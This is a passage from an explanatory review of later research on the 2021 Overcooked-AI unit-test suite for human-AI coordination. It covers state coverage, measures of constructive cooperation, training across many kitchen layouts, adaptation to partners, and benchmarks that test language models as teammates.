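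The researchers call their conclusions about particular training methods "more preliminary" than their conclusion about the tests. That seems right for populations and ToM partners, where the results vary by layout and the explanations are mostly guesses. The evidence for diverse starts is stronger, and they are also the easiest of the three changes to make for anyone who already has recordings of people playing.

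## What later research says the tests measure

Suppose an agent needs an onion and its partner has just left one on the counter beside it, but the agent ignores it and walks to the dispenser. The 2021 suite counts this as a failed test of state robustness, but it could have several causes. The agent may never have seen an onion on a counter. It may know how to use one but not be in the habit of taking what its partner offers. Or it may not have noticed that this partner has been supplying onions since the game began.

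Knott and colleagues sort their tests by what counts as success, so the categories don't show why an agent fails. Later studies give evidence about the causes of failure, mostly without using unit tests.

### Coping with unfamiliar states

In *OvercookedV2*, Tobias Gessler and colleagues at Oxford cite the 2021 paper as evidence that agents see too little variety of states in training. They examine how far this explains why agents fail with new partners.

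A toy game shows how a lack of practice can look like bad teamwork. An agent called Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N numbered bulbs. The bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button Alice presses, so a second agent, Bob, can always name the animal. But pairs that had trained together failed when the researchers swapped partners, because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob that had trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all the Alices.

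To look for the same effect in Overcooked-AI, the researchers compared self-play with cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and another ten with a modified procedure:

1. Let the agents play in every pairing, and save every tenth state.
2. Train each agent in self-play, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. Repeat both steps, for ten rounds in all.

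The agents never train with each other, so they cannot learn each other's habits that way. They only practise in the situations that mixed pairs get into. The total amount of training is the same as in ordinary self-play.

| Layout | Cross-play score, ordinary self-play | Cross-play score, saved starting states | Remaining gap to self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 1 |
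| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 44 |

The researchers conclude that Overcooked mostly tests state coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible states an agent has practised in, and that it is a poor benchmark for coordination with new partners. The large gains support the first conclusion, but the gaps of 71 and 44 points are still substantial. The method may also make the agents look slightly better than they are. The saved states came from the same ten agents that later met in the test, and all ten practised from the same stock of states, which could have led them to similar habits. Testing them with partners from outside the group would show how much this matters.

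The same remedy helped much less when the players knew different things. The Oxford researchers built a new version of the game, also called OvercookedV2, in which players see only nearby squares, recipes vary and wrong soups lose points. In some kitchens only one player can see the recipe. Agents in self-play solve this by inventing a code, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, but a partner from another training run can't interpret it.

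Saved starting states raised the average cross-play score only from −81 to −55 and from −30 to −12 in the two kitchens where new partners must work out a code as they play. The same agents scored 161 and 137 with their own training partners. The only large gain, from 36 to 112, came in a small kitchen where the informed player also puts ingredients in the pot. The other player can tell the recipe from what its partner cooks, so it may not need a code.

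#### What this means for the 2021 tests

These results support the 2021 diagnosis that agents see too few states in training. In the 2021 study, diverse starts had raised test scores while validation reward stayed level or fell. A similar change to the starting states in the Oxford experiment greatly raised the reward with new partners, so the higher test scores probably reflected a real improvement. The comparison is loose, though, because Knott and colleagues took their states from human games and trained most agents with human models, not in self-play.

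The results also cast doubt on the category names. An agent may fail to step out of its partner's way because it has never stood in that part of the corridor, rather than because it misjudges the partner. The failure would still lower its agent robustness score, though the cause is an unfamiliar state. This would explain why diverse starts, which don't vary the partner, also improved agent robustness, according to the full paper.

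Both players in Overcooked-AI can see the whole kitchen, so none of the ten test types requires an agent to learn anything about the kitchen that only its partner can see.

### Cooperating when it is optional

An agent that copes with every state could still cook alone and ignore its partner. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured this by counting how often one player's action makes possible a later action by the other. They describe each action *a* by its preconditions, pre(*a*), which must be true before a player can take it, and its effects, add(*a*), which become true afterwards. Two actions by different players are linked if

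add(giver's action) ⊆ pre(receiver's action)

For example, putting an onion on a counter makes "onion on counter" true, and the other player can pick the onion up only if this is true. The link is constructive if the onion ends up in a soup that helps meet the goal and the players are not just passing it back and forth.

The researchers first tested agents with a scripted partner on Counter Circuit, a layout where either player can make soup alone but passing onions across the middle counter is faster. The partner kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook. The agents came from four training methods, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, which all use a varied population of simulated partners.

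The agents mostly left the onions where they were. COLE ignored 89% of its partner's attempts to cooperate, MEP ignored 76%, and HSP and FCP ignored all of them. COLE averaged 0.60 constructive links per game but would have averaged 4.43 if it had played its part in the plan. MEP averaged 0.83 but would have averaged 6.59.

The rewards suggest that this was more than a refusal to cooperate. HSP and FCP served no soup with the scripted partner, although HSP had scored 120 and FCP 60 on the same layout when paired with copies of themselves. An agent that merely preferred to work alone should have fetched its own onions and served some soup. The partner may have been in the way, or the onions piling up on the counters may have confused these agents, as plates had confused the 2019 agents.

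A unit test could help separate these explanations by putting the same onions on the counters and pairing the agent with a partner who does nothing. An agent that uses the onions in this test, but not when the scripted partner supplies them, has trouble with the partner. An agent that fails in both cases probably has trouble using onions from counters.

#### Reward and cooperation with people

Biswas and colleagues then recruited 36 students to play with the same agents on Counter Circuit and on Forced Coordination, where neither player can make soup alone. They compared each team's reward with its number of constructive links:

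| Layout | Is cooperation required? | Correlation of reward with constructive links | Share of people's attempts that agents ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | Yes | 0.81 | 37–41% |
| Counter Circuit | No | 0.19 | 70–98% |

Squaring the correlations shows that about 66% of the variation in reward goes with variation in links on Forced Coordination, but only about 4% on Counter Circuit. A high figure is expected on Forced Coordination, where every soup depends on objects changing hands. On Counter Circuit, a designer who sees a good score learns almost nothing about whether the agent worked with its partner. This is a stronger form of the 2021 complaint about average reward, which was mainly that it hides rare failures, because here reward hides something that happens in most games.

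The shares of ignored attempts are less reliable. The measure treats putting an onion on a counter as an attempt to cooperate, but a person may do it only to free their hands. It also seems to miss cooperation that involves no object, such as stepping aside in a corridor, which the unit tests cover.

Agents can learn to cooperate more if they are rewarded for it. When the researchers added a bonus for constructive links to the training reward of FCP, MEP and HSP, the number of links rose steadily and the task reward stayed about the same. So the ordinary reward probably gave these agents no incentive to use a partner's help.

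#### Does a test depend on the kitchen?

Biswas and colleagues criticize existing measures of teamwork, including Knott and colleagues' in their list, as usually sensitive to the layout and the task. They do not discuss the unit tests in detail, but the criticism applies to those tests too. Each test specifies a position in a particular kitchen, so a new layout needs new tests. An agent's score on Bottleneck may be a poor predictor of how it would do in Room.

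The definition of a constructive link carries over from one kitchen to another, but the counts are not comparable between kitchens. In self-play, COLE averaged 10 constructive links on Counter Circuit and 30 on Forced Coordination, a difference that reflects the kitchens more than COLE. Someone also has to write down the preconditions and effects of every action before the method can work in a new domain. The method saves the labour of writing tests for each layout, but unlike a unit test, it cannot show a designer what the agent should have done at a given moment.

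### Training in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried the many-layout training that Knott and colleagues had suggested. They used a program to generate solvable kitchens, and their agent trained for 3 billion timesteps by playing only with itself, in a different kitchen each game.

They compared it with FCP and with E3T, a form of self-play that adds randomness to the partner's moves. Both trained in a single kitchen and scored zero in all 100 new kitchens that the researchers generated. The agent that had trained in many kitchens could play in the new ones. It also beat the others in cross-play on the five 2019 layouts, even though they had trained on those layouts and it had never seen them.

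This makes the 2021 scores look generous, because those agents took their tests in familiar kitchens.

With 80 human participants on two of the 2019 layouts, the agent trained in many kitchens scored significantly better than FCP but below E3T. Participants still rated it the best partner, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues observed that it was better at getting out of a player's way, even when this reduced the reward. It would presumably do well on a unit test for moving aside, so a test and the average reward could again rank two agents differently. The agent learned to make room for people without training with varied partners.

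Training in varied kitchens does not always prepare an agent for new partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, by Patrick Zhang and colleagues, used a foraging game in which both players must go to the same one of two goals and stay there. With new partners and new goal positions, an agent trained only by self-play in varied environments earned about half as much as one that had also trained with varied partners. Separately trained agents can settle on different habits for choosing a goal, and an agent cannot learn a new partner's habit just by training in more environments.

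Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of variety in Overcooked. They trained several self-play agents across many kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. They then trained a new agent with these versions as partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner's move.

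In games with 73 people, this agent had the highest average score of the six methods tested, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. Agents without the prediction task did worse in cross-play, so that task accounts for some of the improvement, and the result doesn't isolate the value of varied partners.

### Adapting to a partner during play

High scores with many partners don't prove that an agent adapts to each of them. It might have one way of playing that suits nearly everybody. The 2021 memory tests were supposed to detect adaptation, but a planner with almost no memory passed 75% of them.

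Zhang and colleagues have a more direct check. They looked for states that their agent had reached many times with early, middle and late versions of its partners, and compared what it did there. For a state *s*, they calculated

I(A; Z | s) = ⅓ Σ KL( π(a | s, z) ‖ π̄(a | s) )

Here z is the partner's stage of training, and the sum runs over the three stages. π(a | s, z) gives the agent's action probabilities with partners at that stage, and π̄(a | s) is their average over the three. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the agent acts the same way whoever its partner is, the score is zero. An agent without memory scores zero, apart from sampling noise, because its action probabilities depend only on the current state.

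The result was above chance for all eight agents on all five layouts. In one position, the agent holds an onion, the nearer pot needs two more and the farther pot needs one. The agent tends to use the nearer pot when its partner is skilled, apparently relying on the partner to bring the last onion. If the partner is weak, the agent tends to walk to the farther pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

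This is good evidence that the agent reacts to its partner's past play, which the memory tests could not establish. It doesn't show that the reaction is usually right, and it concerns the partner's skill, not their preferences. A unit test built on the same position could add a success condition for each type of partner.

#### Sequence models with rule-based teammates

Other recent attempts at adaptation have gone badly. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models on about 150 million timesteps of OvercookedV2. Such models choose actions by reading a record of earlier play, and they can improve at some single-player tasks just by reading a longer record. The researchers paired them with four families of hand-written teammates that did not appear in training.

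| Player | Average score, familiar kitchens | Average score, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO, trained from recorded games | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

The three models did about as well as random play in familiar kitchens and worse in new ones. They did not improve over 100 games with the same teammate. Larger models, longer records and information about the teammate's actions made little consistent difference.

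These averages reveal little about the agent. In one kitchen, the random player averaged 35 points with the most self-sufficient teammate, which did nearly all the work, and lost about 5 with the least self-sufficient one. A unit test is less prone to this problem when the agent itself must deliver the soup or put down the onion. But Jing and colleagues' models may also have been too weak at cooking to show whether they could adapt, and a unit test would not settle that either.

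#### Language models with scripted teammates

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu et al., 2026) deals with this problem by measuring ability separately. It tests 18 language models on 240 tasks taken from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and coding problems. Each model does a task alone, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, then with a scripted teammate who causes a problem. Only tasks the model can solve alone count towards its score, and a program checks the outcome.

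Wu and colleagues use a method close to that of the 2021 suite, with a fixed situation, a scripted partner and a stated condition for success, though they do not build on the suite or use Overcooked. Gemini 4 Argon at high reasoning effort had the best score, 82.2 out of 100. At their default settings, the models scored 20 to 47 points lower with the troublesome teammate than in the ordinary team. So models far more capable than the 2021 agents still perform a good deal worse when a partner behaves badly.

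The closest equivalent to taking over from a motionless partner is a group of tasks in which something needs doing but nobody asks the model to do it. In one, a supplier announces a price rise while a colleague with a planned order is on leave. GPT-6 Astra found the colleague's order and placed it in time, while Claude Opus 5.5 protected only its own orders. Leading models passed 73% of these tests and open-weight models passed 16%. In a closer study of six models, the model had not detected what needed doing in 88 of 91 failures.

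In negotiations, the leading models failed in a different way. In 99% of runs they asked what a pushy teammate needed, but in 81% they then accepted that teammate's worse split. They reached the best deal for the team in only 14%.

The 2021 suite would not detect an agent that gives in too easily, because all three of its agent robustness tests reward the agent for working around its partner, for example by moving aside. A balanced suite would also need cases where the agent should not give way, such as when it is carrying the finished soup and the partner can easily step back.

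### Has anyone rerun the original suite?

None of these later studies reports running the 2021 suite on its agents, so they don't show whether newer agents would exceed the 65% ceiling. The closest thing to a rerun is the adapted version in Ruhdorfer's 2023 thesis, which used unit tests as one of four checks on an agent, alongside cross-play, partners with strong biases and models of human behaviour.

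The original tests are public, but many newer agents run in a different implementation of the game, so running the tests on them would probably take some conversion work. Agents trained across many kitchen layouts would be the natural choice, since they could play in the four 2021 layouts without training on them first.
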